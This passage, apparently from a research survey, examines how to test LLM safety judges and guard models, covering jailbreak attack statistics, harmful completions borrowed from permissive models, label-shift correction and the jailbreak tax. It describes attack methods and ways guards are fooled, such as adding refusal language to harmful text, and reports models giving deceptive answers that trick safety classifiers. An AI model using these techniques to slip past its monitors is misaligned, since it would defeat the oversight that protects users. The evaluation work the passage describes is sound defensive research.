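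These comparisons are about how often a model fails. A harmful completion that researchers can reproduce is also strong evidence that the model can produce the content at all. In Kaur's simplified account, if an attack would wrongly appear to succeed with probability $\varepsilon$ against a model that lacks the ability, a reproduced success raises the odds that the model has it by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 5 per cent, the factor is 20. Finding no harmful completions barely changes these odds, because a model that has the ability but rarely shows it would probably produce none either. An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could eventually obtain therefore has good reason to look for one success with a strong attack.

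### Attack success and discrimination

Kaur calls the difference between an attack's success rates on safe and unsafe models its discrimination. High discrimination can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. One failure of her campaign with success rates of 10 per cent on safe models and 90 per cent on unsafe ones provides about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 harmless responses to ordinary requests, if the unacceptable rate on those is 0.1 per cent. It also provides more evidence than five failures of the campaign with rates of 85 and 90 per cent.

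The evidence from a strong attack is also easy to overcount. An expert who sends 100 requests and adapts each to the last response has run one trial, not 100. A second independent trial would have to start over with a different operator or random seed.

Evaluators can estimate how often an attack succeeds against an unsafe model by running it on a reference model that they know has the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Making a similar estimate for safe models is harder because it requires a model that evaluators already know is safe. If the target model changes its behaviour in response to signs of a test, the reference model's result makes the attack look more informative than it is. Kaur's calculations also assume independent trials. She considers how adaptive attacks perform on very rare harms to be the most important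 open question.

An attack's ability to distinguish safer models from less safe ones matters much less for testing a judge. An attack that succeeds equally often against every model lacks this ability, but it supplies plenty of harmful completions. A team may therefore want one attack to measure the model and another to build the judge's benchmark.

### Objections and replies

Some strong attacks are expensive, and each new model or safeguard may require a fresh search. But the restyled requests needed only one automated rewrite and one query each. Researchers can also use small tests to forecast success over many more attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each query is to produce a harmful response, then uses the highest probabilities to predict failures across up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. *Efficient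 Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a distribution of difficulty to the number of successes on each problem, then calculates the success rate for more attempts. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, a method of this kind needed 100 to 10,000 times less computing than fitting the power law directly. Forecasts can reduce the cost of measuring a model, but they don't produce harmful completions for testing a judge.

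A more serious objection is that a successful attack may produce text that would help someone commit a crime. Annotators have to read that text, and a public benchmark would distribute it. Nguyen and colleagues advise protecting annotators from unnecessary exposure and releasing enough material for an audit while handling sensitive outputs carefully. A team could publish only the human labels and the judge's probabilities, which are enough to recompute ECE and the Brier score, but testing a new judge would then require access to the restricted text. The team could instead leave out the most dangerous subjects, but then it would not know how the judge performs on them.

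Attacks on a commercial service may also breach its terms of use. The usual solution is to ask the developer for permission, as independent evaluators can do before a model's release. The developer then has some say over who tests its model and how, which is awkward if the tests are meant to check the developer's own claims.

Some people object that results from stronger attacks can't be compared with earlier results. Defenders reply that a team can run the old attacks alongside the new ones, and that comparable results are of little use if they no longer reflect what an attacker could obtain.

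The objection that a strong attack may not resemble real misuse is harder to answer. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 ordinary chatbot queries and found that the benchmark requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the ordinary queries. She didn't measure how closely the benchmark requests resemble real attacks, and she knows of no large public collection of real attacks. The argument for stronger attacks is that judges should be tested on the responses misusers would obtain, but without such a collection, researchers can't check whether restyled requests or any other strong attack produces similar responses.

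## The case for taking harmful completions from other models

A judge needs examples of harm, but they don't have to come from a particular model. Working malware does the same damage whether a closed model or a small open-weight one wrote it. A team that only wants to test its judge therefore doesn't need to bypass the closed model's defences. It can take harmful completions from open-weight models that readily comply, from a helpful-only model (a version without the training that makes it refuse), or from a model instructed to write harmful examples. It can then add refusals from well-aligned models. This costs little, other researchers can repeat it with the same downloaded weights, and nobody risks a suspended account.

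Suppose the team in the opening example collects 200 harmful completions from open-weight models and its judge flags 180. Recall is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 85 to 93. The closed model's 980 harmless responses give the false-positive rate, which is about 1 per cent if the judge flags ten of them. At the closed model's harmful rate of 2 per cent, precision is then about 64 per cent. The closed model's 20 harmful completions would have given a much wider interval for recall. But the calculation is right only if the judge flags the closed model's harmful completions as often as those from the open-weight models.

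### How WildGuardMix combines its sources

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduces WildGuardMix, a dataset of 92,000 labelled examples for training and testing guard models. To build it, Rao and colleagues sent synthetic requests to GPT-3.5 and seven open-weight models. Three of the seven were Dolphin models, community versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral with little or no refusal training. Some requests included an instruction to comply and others an instruction to refuse, so the same models could supply both kinds of response. GPT-4 then labelled the results, and Rao and colleagues recategorised responses that had not followed the instruction. People checked 500 items and agreed with 95 per cent of GPT-4's refusal labels but only 82 per cent of its labels for harmful responses.

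GPT-4 also wrote some of the harder examples. In one group, the user makes several requests at once. GPT-4 wrote the responses that refused a harmful request, but it refused so reliably that Rao and colleagues had to get the harmful versions from the other models. In that group, which model wrote a response is therefore evidence of whether the response is harmful.

Taking completions from other models provides plenty of harmful examples, but people still have to agree on which ones are harmful. The human-labelled test set initially had 1,725 pairs of a request and a response, and three annotators read each pair. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (similar to Cohen's kappa, but for more than two annotators), was 0.72 on whether a response was a refusal and 0.50 on whether it was harmful.

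### Correcting for a different harmful rate

A combined dataset usually has a much higher rate of harmful responses than the closed model does, so probabilities that are right for the dataset will be too high for the model's responses. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example in which even the best possible classifier, perfectly calibrated when two classes are equally common, needs correcting when one class makes up 80 per cent of the data.

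The correction follows from Bayes' theorem. For a response $x$ and a harmful rate $\pi$, the odds that the response is harmful are

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{harmful})}{p(x\mid\text{harmless})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The first factor on the right measures how much more common such a text is among harmful responses than among harmless ones. The second is the prior odds, which depend only on the harmful rate. If the first factor stays the same and the harmful rate changes, we can replace the old prior odds with the new:

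$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}.$$

*Shift Happens* (2021) gives an equivalent formula for any number of classes.

Suppose a judge gives a response a score of 0.50 on a dataset where 45 per cent of responses are harmful, as in HarmBench's validation set. The old odds are 1. The prior odds fall from $0.45/0.55\approx0.818$ to $0.02/0.98\approx0.0204$, a ratio of about 0.025. The new odds are therefore about 0.025, which is a probability of about 0.024. The same ratio applies to every other score:

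| Score at a 45% harmful rate | Old odds | New odds | Probability at a 2% harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 2.5 | 0.71 |

A response needs an original score of about 0.976 before it is more likely than not to be harmful at the lower rate.

The correction depends on well-calibrated scores. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that classifiers are often over-confident and need calibrating first. If a judge gives 0.99 where 0.90 would be right, the corrected probability is 0.71 instead of 0.18. Most of the guards that Liu and colleagues tested were over-confident, so a team would have to recalibrate them on the combined dataset before applying the formula.

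The team also needs to know the new harmful rate. If it found 20 harmful completions in 1,000 responses, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.3 to 3.1 per cent, and the corrected value of a 0.50 score would range from 0.016 to 0.038. This uncertainty is small compared with the error of leaving the score at 0.50.

### What goes wrong when the sources differ

The formula assumes label shift, which *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) expresses as two conditions. In the notation used here, they are

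$$p_{\text{old}}(x\mid y)=p_{\text{new}}(x\mid y),\qquad P_{\text{old}}(y)\neq P_{\text{new}}(y).$$

The first condition requires each class to keep the same mix of texts.

Now let the harmful responses come from an open-weight model $A$ and the harmless ones from the closed model $C$. The first condition holds for the harmless class, because those responses really do come from $C$. It fails for the harmful class unless $A$ writes harmful completions just as $C$ would. Writing $H$ for harmful and $S$ for harmless, the evidence that a text provides in the combined dataset is

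$$\frac{p_A(x\mid H)}{p_C(x\mid S)}=\frac{p_C(x\mid H)}{p_C(x\mid S)}\times\frac{p_A(x\mid H)}{p_C(x\mid H)}.$$

The team wants the first factor on the right. The second reflects only the difference between the two models, and changing the prior odds does not remove it.

For example, suppose 60 per cent of $A$'s harmful completions contain a numbered list, but only 10 per cent of $C$'s completions do, whether harmful or not. A list from $C$ is then no evidence of harm. But in the combined dataset, a list multiplies the odds of harm by six, and the absence of one multiplies them by $0.4/0.9\approx0.44$. A judge trained or recalibrated on this dataset would therefore underestimate the probability of harm for the 90 per cent of $C$'s harmful completions that contain no list.

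A judge that has never seen the combined dataset can't have learned this false clue from it. Its measured recall may still be wrong for $C$, since its accuracy varies with the model that wrote the response. Taking both classes from each of several models, as Rao and colleagues mostly did, makes the source a much weaker clue to the label. But if a closed model contributed none of the harmful examples, they may still differ from the harmful completions it would write.

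### Guards that mistake refusal language for safety

There is direct evidence that guard models learn false clues of this kind. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined 21,286 responses to harmful requests in WildGuardMix. All 10,651 refusals among them were labeled "harmless". In GR-Train, the training data for the guard model GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful". They suspected that guards trained on such data would treat refusal language as proof of safety, even in a response that also supplies harmful content.

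They tested nine guards on the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardMix's test set. They added refusal language to each response, left the harmful content unchanged, and counted a failure if any of three expressions changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they repeated the test with three sentences that were not refusals. The table gives failures as a percentage of all 282 responses:

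| Guard model | Training data | With refusal language | With control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Undisclosed | 6.0 | 3.9 |
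| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

WildGuard caught only 67.4 per cent of the harmful responses to begin with, and refusal language made it change its verdict on more than half of those. The control sentences had almost no effect on it, so editing the text does not by itself explain the change. For the two guards trained on Aegis2 data, refusal language did little more damage than the control sentences.

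WildGuard also labels each response as a refusal or as compliance. In 38 per cent of the cases where its verdict changed to harmless, this label did not change from compliance to refusal. Refusal language therefore affected the guard's verdict even when the guard did not classify the response as a refusal.

The count of 10,651 harmless refusals is weaker evidence than the experiment, because it partly follows from how the labels were defined. Rao and colleagues classify a response that refuses and then complies as compliance. They also asked GPT-4 about harm only when the response was not a refusal. Any harmful response containing refusal language would therefore be labeled harmful compliance. Feng and colleagues counted the labels but did not report how many of the 8,341 harmful responses contain refusal language.

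The comparison between guards can't show that training data alone causes the failures either. Llama Guard 3's smaller version failed almost three times as often as its larger one, and the 8-billion-parameter guards with undisclosed training data did nearly as well as those trained on Aegis2. But size doesn't explain why WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, failed about six times as often as the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. A cleaner experiment would train the same guard separately on each dataset.

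A benchmark could fail to expose a judge that detects refusals perfectly but cannot recognise harm. If such a judge labelled every refusal harmless and everything else harmful, it would correctly label 89 per cent of the 21,286 responses that Feng and colleagues examined, with 100 per cent recall and 78 per cent precision. Combining openly harmful text from permissive models with plain refusals from closed ones makes this judge look good, because the dataset then lacks harmful completions that also contain refusal language. Successful attacks on well-aligned models may well produce more of these mixed responses than a permissive model would.

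Feng and colleagues also repaired the guards without retraining them, by finding the internal components in each guard that contributed to wrong verdicts and switching them off. Across seven guards (they left out the two trained on Aegis2 data), the average failure rate fell from 16.4 to 3.4 per cent, slightly below the average of about 4.2 per cent that the control sentences had caused before the repair. On BeaverTails, which they had not used to choose the components, failures fell from 17.0 to 4.0 per cent.

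The repair may have made some guards more likely to label any response harmful. The small Llama Guard 3's recall on unaltered responses rose from 64 to 77 per cent, but its F1 fell slightly, which implies its precision dropped from about 70 to 56 per cent. The extra false alarms would matter a great deal at a low harmful rate. The average F1 across the seven guards barely changed.

### Varied safe responses in Aegis2

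Supporters of borrowed text can answer that the fault lies in how a dataset is built. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) had too few refusals in *Aegis2.0* because they had generated its responses with Mistral-7B, an early open-weight model that complied with many harmful requests. To balance the data, they had Gemma-2-27B write 5,200 safe responses to harmful requests. Some were direct refusals, while others offered different help, explained the possible consequences, gave educational information or moved the conversation to a safer topic. With this variety, a guard can't rely on stock refusals to recognise safe text.

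The extra responses had a mixed effect on ordinary accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues trained a guard with and without them and compared F1 on three sets of responses:

| Test set | With the added safe responses | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.883 | 0.847 |
| WildGuardMix test set | 0.757 | 0.771 |
| Aegis2 test set | 0.866 | 0.876 |

Feng and colleagues did not test what happens when harmful responses contain refusal language. The low failure rates they found fit the idea that varied safe responses help, but this comparison can't confirm it.

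Aegis2 also takes its harmful responses from a different model than many of its safe ones. Mistral wrote the harmful responses, while Gemma wrote 5,200 that are all meant to be safe, about 30 per cent of the request-response pairs. A guard could learn to associate Gemma's style with safety, and testing it on harmful text with added refusal language would not reveal this. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset needs responses from a wider range of models. A more direct remedy would be to have Gemma write some of the harmful examples and Mistral more of the safe ones.

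### Probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels

A refusal may conceal a model that came close to complying, and a yes-or-no label discards that information. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, try to keep it. Their guard reads the beginning of a response, along with the probabilities the model gave to other possible words, and estimates the chance that the finished response will be unsafe. To create a training target, they stop the model after a few tokens, let it continue from that point 16 separate times and have a judge label each result. The target is the share labelled unsafe:

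$$\widetilde C=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{n=1}^{16}J(R^{(n)}),$$

where $J(R^{(n)})$ is 1 if the $n$th finished response is unsafe and 0 otherwise. If four of the 16 are unsafe, the target is 0.25.

ProbGuard was tested on three open-weight models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and three sets of requests. After ten tokens, its ECE ranged from 0.007 to 0.099 over the nine combinations, and its Brier score from 0.004 to 0.069. It had the lowest Brier score in all nine and the lowest ECE in eight. The abstract claims the best calibration in all nine, but in one case another guard, ShieldHead, had an ECE of 0.094 to ProbGuard's 0.099. A version trained with Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.028 on responses from Llama 3 and 0.007 on responses from Gemma 2, so calibration can carry over between model families, which gives some support for using data from other models.

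These figures measure agreement with the sampled targets, which depend on an automated judge. Huang and colleagues trained that judge, and it matched the existing annotations on one test set 94.3 per cent of the time. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each flagged between 39 and 49 per cent of the responses annotated as harmless in that set. Either these three large models wrongly flag many harmless responses, or they apply a different standard of harm. A low ECE here therefore doesn't establish that ProbGuard's probabilities would match the judgments of human readers who followed different rules.

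For a closed model that nearly always refuses, most targets would be zero. Suppose every partial response has a 2 per cent chance of ending in a harmful completion. Then 72 per cent of the targets would be 0, 24 per cent would be 1/16, and only 4 per cent would be higher. A guard that ignored the text and always output 0.02 would have an ECE close to 0 and a Brier score of about 0.001, better than any of ProbGuard's nine results. If the risk were instead concentrated in a few partial responses that were certain to turn harmful, every target would be 0 or 1, which is the same as using yes-or-no labels, with as few harmful examples as before.

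The judge's errors would distort the targets further. Huang and colleagues report that their judge catches 94.4 per cent of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5.8 per cent of harmless ones. With those error rates and a true risk of 2 per cent, the average target would be about 7.6 per cent, and most of that would come from false alarms.

Outsiders also can't easily apply the method to closed models. It requires access that a model's developer has: the 50 most likely tokens at every step, with their probabilities, and the ability to restart the model from a chosen point.

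### Versions of a model that refuse less

Developers can also reduce the difference in sources by testing another version of the same model. A helpful-only version shares much of the released model's knowledge and style, and it can produce as many harmful completions as a judge benchmark needs. Developers can instead keep the refusal training and switch off the classifiers around the model. Government institutes can get either kind of access if the developer agrees.

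Anthropic's published tests of Opus 5.5 without its production safeguards are an example of the second approach, but outsiders would need the responses themselves, with human labels, to test a judge. Results from models without refusal training are harder to find. Kaur notes that laboratories almost never report attack results, even for their own reference models.

A helpful-only model gives plenty of harmful completions, but it is unlikely to hedge or start with a refusal, so its responses may lack the mixture of refusal language and harm that caused errors in WildGuard. A model with only its classifiers switched off should give more realistic responses when attacks succeed, but it may still refuse most requests.

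Most outside researchers can't repeat either kind of test because they don't have the weights to retrain the model and can't control its classifiers. A developer that gave everyone a helpful-only model would undo its own safeguards, so access depends on a private agreement with the developer. Some researchers have called for wider access.

Outsiders can check the central assumption on open-weight models. Rao and colleagues used both the standard Llama 3 and a Dolphin version of it. A team could use the same requests to collect harmful completions from the Dolphin version and from successful attacks on the standard one, then have people label both sets. If a judge's recall were much lower on the attacked model's completions, the borrowed completions would overstate how well the judge performs on that model. Similar recall on both would support borrowing for that pair of models, though a current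 closed model could still behave differently.

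## Do stronger attacks produce the harm that the benchmark is meant to measure?

Suppose a stronger attack raises the number of flagged responses in the opening example from 20 to 200 per 1,000. The team has 200 harmful completions only if its judge flagged all of them correctly. Some may be harmless text that the judge wrongly flagged. Others may comply with the request but give garbled or false instructions, and whether those count as harmful depends on how the benchmark defines harm.

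### Human labels on flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared judges with people on 6,642 responses to attacks. The researchers drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench's 400 text requests and sent them to four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 32B, and Gemma 3 models with 1 and 27 billion parameters. They left out closed models, partly because harmful queries often got accounts suspended. They used five methods:

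| Method | Access needed | Judge's role during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, sampled repeatedly | Queries | None |
| Automated search | Weights | None |
| Automated search with judge feedback | Weights | Guides the search |
| Up to 10,000 tries per request | Queries | Picks the response most likely to be harmful |
| Rewriting by a second language model | Queries | Gives feedback on each rewrite |

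The paper counts the last method among those that work without a judge's feedback, although its own description of the method includes that feedback.

An automated judge first scored every response, and people labelled only those it flagged. They used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired outside labellers for the other 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the outside assignments and agreed with 95 per cent of the verdicts. Like HarmBench's annotators, the labellers judged whether the model had complied, even if its instructions would fail in practice. A label of "harmless" therefore means that the model refused or sidestepped the request.

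The paper reports "harmful (1437, 78%)" and "harmless (5205, 22%)", but 1,437 is 22 per cent of the total of 6,642. The percentages are probably swapped, because the paper also reports that the number of responses falls as the score rises from 1 to 5. If it falls at every step, the three harmful scores can cover at most 60 per cent of the responses, so 78 per cent can't be harmful. The abstract in the ICML 2026 listing repeats the total but doesn't say how many responses were harmful.

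Correcting for false alarms would lower a reported success rate of 50 per cent to 39 per cent if people confirmed 78 per cent of the flagged responses, and to 11 per cent if they confirmed only 22 per cent. The 22 per cent figure is an average over attacks that contributed different numbers of responses, so it doesn't apply to any single attack.

The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's Llama 2 classifier. They used 2,746 of the responses, half harmful and half harmless for each pair of model and attack, so that guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57 per cent according to the text and 53 per cent according to a figure caption. On responses to repeated plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45 per cent of the time for Llama 3.1 and 58 per cent for the larger Gemma.

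Changing the threshold for flagging a response would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1's responses, JailJudge's AUROC was 0.64 when the automated search ran without judge feedback and 0.48, slightly worse than chance, when it ran with feedback. Both scores are low partly because the first judge had already removed the easy refusals, so they don't show that judges perform at chance on everything an attack produces. Responses from the larger models were somewhat easier to judge, so closed models' responses might be too, but the paper includes no test of this.

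The judges tended to make the same mistakes. When three of the four judges were wrong about a response, the accuracy of the fourth fell as low as 17 per cent. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. A majority vote therefore protects against errors less than it seems to. This is another reason for caution about the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, where three models voted on each response.

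The paper corrects inflated success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, as Gao also suggests. In one comparison, the method that allowed up to 10,000 tries had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. In a hypothetical example of how this can happen, one attack gets flagged responses on 90 of 100 requests, but the judge's precision is 20 per cent, so the corrected rate is 18 per cent. Another attack gets flagged responses on only 40 requests, but the judge's precision is 70 per cent, so the corrected rate is 28 per cent.

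The multiplication is too harsh if the first attack collects several flagged responses per request. If the judge's errors are independent, the formula for repeated attempts also gives the chance that at least one flagged response is harmful. At 20 per cent precision, that chance is 20 per cent for one flagged response, 67 per cent for five and 89 per cent for ten. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses before declaring a success. But if a judge wrongly flags one evasive answer to a request, it will probably wrongly flag similar answers too, so five flagged responses may be much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

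The researchers also found no consistent rise in how harmful people rated the flagged responses as the attacks progressed. They suggest that attacks mainly stop the model from refusing and do little to make its answers more harmful. This is weaker evidence against attacks than it may seem, because an attack could produce many more compliant responses as it went on even if the average flagged response never became more harmful.

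### False alarms over many attempts

Even a very accurate judge will eventually make a mistake if it sees enough responses. By the same formula, a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent has a 39 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. The table gives the chance of at least one false alarm for other rates and budgets, assuming independent errors:

| Harmless responses per request | False-positive rate 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
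|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 39% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% |

At 10,000 tries per request, a judge would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless response in 195,000 to keep the chance of any false alarm on that request at 5 per cent. The most cautious judge in Gao's test wrongly flagged about one in 160.

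Suppose a team makes 100 attempts on each of 100 requests against a model that never gives a harmful completion. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent would flag about 50 of the 10,000 responses, spread over about 39 requests. If one flagged response counts as a success, the team would report that the attack succeeded on 39 per cent of requests. It could discover the mistake by reading the 50 or so flagged responses. False positives may cluster on a few requests that the judge tends to misclassify, which would lower the 39 per cent but leave the number of flagged responses about the same.

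Real harmful completions accumulate in the same way. If a model gives one in 0.5 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one in 100 attempts is also 39 per cent. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* proposes a way to predict success over 1,000 attempts from 100 samples. But a forecast based on a judge's verdicts will extrapolate from false alarms as well as real successes, and only checking the flagged responses can tell them apart.

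### Answers that comply but are wrong

An attack that gets a model to comply can also make its answer worse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with harmless questions that have known answers rather than with harmful requests, because even experts may find it hard to tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, and harder competition problems from the MATH dataset. They then made models refuse these questions, either by instruction or by fine-tuning. The instruction made Llama 3.1 70B, for example, refuse 99.6 per cent of the school maths problems. For Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to mention subjects such as bombs, and the model's own safety training made it refuse 92.8 per cent of them.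 To check that odd wording alone was not the problem, they also reworded the questions to mention unicorns and other unexpected but harmless things.

The researchers then ran eight attacks and marked the answers. Their measure, the jailbreak tax, compares accuracy before the model learned to refuse, $A_0$, with accuracy among the answers it gave under attack, $A_1$:

$$\text{tax}=\frac{A_0-A_1}{A_0}.$$

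$A_1$ excludes refusals, so it measures the quality of the answers regardless of how often an attack succeeds. Before it learned to refuse, Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9 per cent of the school maths problems. An attack in which another language model rewrites the request had a tax of about 91 per cent, so only about 8 per cent of the answers it obtained were right.

On the hardest MATH problems, the same model's normal accuracy was 44.5 per cent. The rewriting attack cut that by more than 80 per cent, to below 9 per cent, and two other attacks cut it by more than 40 per cent. The rewriting attack's tax was highest on the easier school problems, so the tax did not rise steadily with difficulty. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got answers to more than 99 per cent of the questions, but the tax reached 26 per cent. Attacks with high success rates did not reliably have a low tax or a high one.

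The refusal training had not erased the models' knowledge. When Nikolić and colleagues simply overrode the instruction to refuse, accuracy returned to normal. An attack that used very long prompts also did little damage to accuracy, but it succeeded on fewer than 20 per cent of the biosecurity questions.

Tests on maths problems may overstate how much attacks degrade answers to ordinary harmful requests. Changing one number in a maths problem changes its answer, whereas a request for a threatening letter can be heavily reworded without changing what is needed. In one version of the attack, the researchers tried to limit this effect by telling the rewriting model to leave the question itself unchanged. They also proposed a more direct test, in which developers would give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training. The researchers could then compare answers produced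 with and without the attack on harmful tasks whose results can be checked, for example in cybersecurity.

How much the tax matters for a judge benchmark depends on the benchmark's labelling rules. Suppose an attack produces 200 compliant answers to tasks that the model would normally get right 90 per cent of the time, and the tax cuts that accuracy by 80 per cent. Only 36 of the answers would be correct. The annotators for HarmBench and *A Coin Flip for Safety* would label all 200 harmful because the model tried to comply. A benchmark that counts only usable help as harmful would have 36 harmful completions and 164 harmless ones.

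### Empty successes and how judges handle them

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) raised this problem before anyone measured the tax in this way. It studied attacks that appear to succeed but give the attacker little of value. Nikolić and colleagues report that the StrongREJECT team ran attacks on models without safety training, and also found that the attacks lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Such models have no refusals to overcome, so a drop in the quality of their answers must come from the attack itself. The StrongREJECT team still relied on a language model to grade the harmful answers.

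In the same year, Mei and colleagues introduced BabyBLUE, a benchmark for telling real harm from hallucination. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, their work and a later study by Yan and colleagues showed that many supposedly successful attacks produced hallucinated or useless instructions, and that judges respond more to malicious-sounding language than to real harmful knowledge. Panfilov and colleagues (2025) found that models may answer deceptively, with text that sounds harmful enough to fool a safety classifier. All of these responses would enter a dataset as harmful completions if nobody checked the judge.

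Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HarmMetric Eval*, built a benchmark around the stricter definition. A response is harmful only if some part of it is unsafe, addresses the request and gives sound, effective help. For each request, judges see four harmful responses and eight harmless ones:

| Responses per request | Kind | How the researchers obtained them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Harmful | Plain requests to models without safety training |
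| 2 | Harmful | Attacks on models with safety training |
| 3 | Safe | A refusal, a warning and a suggested alternative |
| 3 | Irrelevant | Harmful answers to unrelated requests |
| 2 | Useless | A repetition of the request and an empty promise to help |

People reviewed all the harmful responses against the three criteria. The benchmark has more than 3,500 request-response pairs and scores a judge on whether it ranks harmful responses above harmless ones, so it can compare judges that use different scales.

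None of the nearly 20 existing judges and metrics scored above 0.823 out of 1. Judges based on language models tended to overrate empty promises to help, even when instructed to treat such responses as harmless. In some attack-generated data, a judge with this fault would count every cheerful opening sentence as a successful attack. Yang and colleagues improved on the existing judges by adding their three criteria to the instructions and fine-tuning a model on only 300 examples.

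Two measures of word overlap, ROUGE and METEOR, did better than the language-model judges. They compare each response with a harmful reference answer to the same request, which helps on this benchmark because an empty promise or an answer to an unrelated request will share few words with the reference. Using them elsewhere would require a reference answer for every request, and a harmful response that took a different approach might get a low score. The result is better evidence of a specific weakness in language-model judges than that counting shared words works well in general.

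### Attacks that cost little quality

Attacks on models with safety training can produce harm even under a strict definition. Half of HarmMetric Eval's harmful examples came from attacks, and people confirmed that these responses gave usable help. Some begin with a refusal and then give the help, a pattern that text borrowed from permissive models may lack. Others present the content as fiction or education. But because the researchers selected the examples, the set doesn't show what share of an attack's apparent successes would pass the same review.

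There was little earlier evidence that attacks can leave the quality of an answer intact. Nikolić and colleagues cite AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark of harmful tasks for models that use software tools, which found little loss of quality but tested only one attack. In their own results, most attacks reduced quality about as much on Llama 3.1 405B as on the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which gave no reason to expect the problem to disappear with larger models.

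Newer closed models give a different result. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 attacks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five biology benchmarks. The attacks reduced performance less in more capable models. At maximum thinking effort, Opus 4.6 lost very little performance under nearly all the attacks. The paper concludes that developers should not argue that a model is safe by assuming attacks will make its answers worse.

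This is better evidence about a current closed model than the losses on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, though it comes from one family of models and one subject. The paper calls for the same test on other model families and on chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. It measured the quality of answers separately from how often attacks succeed, and most of its attacks don't get past the classifiers that Anthropic uses in production. A team attacking the public service might therefore still collect few harmful completions, but those would be more likely to contain usable help.

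The biology result doesn't settle whether judges label such completions correctly. Correct answers to multiple-choice questions are easy to verify, but a judge has to decide whether a long response to a harmful request provides what the user requested. The human-labelled evidence of false alarms in *A Coin Flip for Safety* comes entirely from open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. A test on 2026 closed models would need people to label each response to an attack twice, once for whether the model complied and once for whether the response gives usable help.

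### Distorted responses as test material

Even failed attacks can be useful for testing a judge. A judge that screens a real service will see evasive, garbled and half-compliant text, and its developer needs to know how the judge handles such text. *Judge Reliability Harness* tested four judges on four benchmarks and found that none was reliable on all four. Changes in formatting, paraphrasing or length could be enough to cause errors. *Know Thy Judge* found that changing the style of responses could alter a judge's error rate by up to 0.24.

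On this argument, the 5,205 responses that *A Coin Flip for Safety* apparently found harmless are among its most valuable data. The first judge wrongly flagged each one, so they test for false alarms far better than the same number of plain refusals. The search for harmful examples also produces such responses as a by-product. If 22 per cent of flagged responses are harmful, a team would have to label about 1,250 to find 270 harmful ones, and would also get nearly 1,000 difficult harmless ones.

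The researchers released two datasets. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raises average accuracy to 70 per cent. Some of that rise comes simply from choosing requests by the judges' accuracy. JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses that at most one of the four judges labelled correctly. ReliableBench is better suited to measuring a model, since fewer of the reported successes will be mistakes. JudgeStressTest shows more about where a judge fails, but the judge's error rates will be much higher than on ordinary responses.

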